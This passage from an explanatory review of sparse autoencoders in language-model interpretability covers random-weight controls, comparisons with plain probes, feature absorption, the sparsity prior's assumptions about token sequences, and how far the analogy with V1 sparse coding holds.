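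They then trained autoencoders on real language models with some of the weights fixed at random values or held close to them. These autoencoders came close to fully trained ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing with a few features (0.69 against 0.72) and editing the model's answers (0.73 against 0.72). Two of the three controls fixed either the encoder or the decoder directions completely. The third let each direction move until its cosine with the starting direction fell to 0.8, which leaves room for a cosine of 0.6 with almost any other direction. Two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so the autoencoders in this third control could still learn a good deal.

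### Comparisons with plain probes

An autoencoder computes its features from the activations, so by the data processing inequality the features can't contain more information about a concept than the activations do. They could still represent that information in a format that is easier to decode. If a concept had its own feature, a probe might learn the concept from fewer or noisier examples.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether sparse autoencoders improve probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks, mainly with Gemma-2-9B. For each task, they trained plain probes on the model's activations and other probes on the 16 or 128 autoencoder features that differed most between the two answers, then picked the probe that did best on validation data. With plenty of data, they picked an autoencoder probe for 14 tasks, and average test performance was slightly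 lower than when they chose among plain probes only. Adding autoencoder probes also gave no overall gain when examples were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled.

An earlier, more positive result may have depended on a weak comparison. When Kantamneni and colleagues let the autoencoder probes use the whole text instead of only its last token, the probes' win rate rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% when the plain probes could also use the whole text.

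The features also generalised less well than their labels suggested. One that seemed to detect mentions of living rooms ranked English sentences almost perfectly, scoring 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing, but it scored 0.64 on French translations. It responded to the English phrase but not to the French one.

SAEBench, which scored more than 200 autoencoders on eight measures, reports a more favourable comparison, in which a few features identified concepts much better than the same number of raw values from the residual stream. This is a weak test, because there is little reason for one raw value to match a concept, and a plain probe uses all the raw values. Karvonen and colleagues also note that other methods beat sparse autoencoders on several of the benchmark's tasks.

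The autoencoders' features could still be the model's own even though a probe outperformed them. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that even the model's true features might give a probe only a mild advantage. But a clear advantage would have been evidence in the autoencoders' favour, and they did not show one.

### What the sparsity penalty assumes about language

Even a perfect search can give misleading features. Suppose a model marks every mammal along *φ₁* and adds *φ₂* for pigs, so that text about a pig produces (1, 1). As with the two pixels, a single feature along *φ₃* incurs a smaller penalty than separate "mammal" and "pig" features. The sparse code therefore uses a "pig" feature that also represents being a mammal, and the "mammal" feature does not activate for pigs. Researchers call this feature absorption. Karvonen and colleagues describe how a feature for words starting with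 S might respond to 95% of such words and miss the rest for no apparent reason.

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* (Dorrell, 2026) derives conditions that any optimal set of features must meet. One condition is that no feature is active only when another is active. An optimal autoencoder therefore cannot have a "pig" feature nested inside a "mammal" feature, so the absence of such hierarchies among its features is not evidence about whether the model has them. Dorrell also reports that real autoencoders meet these conditions on their training data but increasingly violate them as the data becomes less similar.

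Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, object to the penalty's assumptions about sequences of words. As in Olshausen and Field's model, the penalty amounts to a prior over the coefficients. Summing the penalties over tokens is equivalent to multiplying their prior probabilities, which treats each token's features as independent of its neighbours'. The penalty also assumes that the number of active features follows the same distribution throughout a text. In the language models they examined, the preceding 500 tokens accounted for up to 80% of the variance in a token's activations, and the number of dimensions the activations occupied grew as the text went on. They propose splitting each activation into a part predictable from the context and a remainder, and requiring only the remainder to be sparse.

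A mistaken prior doesn't always distort the result. For example, an autoencoder can still assign the same feature to ten tokens in a row if that fits the activations. A fixed limit on the number of active features is more restrictive. Lubana and colleagues prove that if the limit is too low for the structure of the activations, even very similar activations will get different sets of features. They compare this to neuroscience, where recordings of large populations revealed structured patterns that led some researchers to abandon the idea that units fire independently.

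### How far the parallel with V1 goes

Olshausen and Field's learned filters resembled the receptive fields of V1 cells, which supported sparse coding as a description of natural images but left open whether later brain areas used those units. Similarly, if a sparse autoencoder reconstructs a model's activations well with interpretable features, that supports its description of the activations but leaves open whether later layers use the features. Its training only compares the activation *h* with the reconstruction *ĥ* and doesn't involve the later layers.

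Researchers often replace the activation *h* with its reconstruction *ĥ* inside the model and check whether the model still predicts the next word well. If it does, the features together preserve what the later layers need. This can't test the features individually, because the later layers receive only their sum. For example, the vector (1, 1) has the same effect whether it comes from *φ₁* and *φ₂* or from *φ₃* alone.

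The evidence is weaker than it was for V1 in one respect. Olshausen and Field could compare their filters with cells that physiologists had measured independently, but nobody has an independent list of a language model's features, so researchers rely on how easy the features are to interpret. That measure can mislead, as in a study of word vectors by Murphy and colleagues that Klindt and colleagues describe. Making the vectors sparse raised an interpretability score from 46% to 92%, but the sparse vectors predicted people's behaviour and fMRI responses only about as well as the dense ones.

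Defenders of sparse autoencoders reply that features can be tested by intervention, which is much easier in a language model than in V1. One test in SAEBench replaces the strengths of selected features for the word "Paris" with their strengths for "Tokyo". The edit succeeds if the model then outputs Japan as the country Paris is in but still outputs French as the language spoken there. Removing small groups of features from Gemma-2-9B also changed its answers to factual statements. These results show that some features can control what a model does. But Korznikov and colleagues' partly random autoencoders did as well on the editing test as fully trained ones, so passing it is poor evidence that training has found the model's own units. Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that stable features matter more for prediction is better evidence, though it concerns large groups of features.

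Their other reply is that autoencoders are useful even if the features are not the model's own. *Position* (2025) argues that the negative results concern concepts researchers already know, while autoencoders are especially good at discovering unknown ones, such as a hidden source of bias. Kantamneni and colleagues found an example in a dataset of human and AI-written texts. A feature that separated the two fairly well responded mostly to punctuation. The AI-written texts tended to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space, so a probe could succeed without detecting anything about the writing itself. They later reached the same conclusion by looking at the words a plain probe responded to most. Still, the autoencoder feature had led them to a flaw they weren't looking for, and they could confirm it by counting the final characters, without assuming anything about how the model works.
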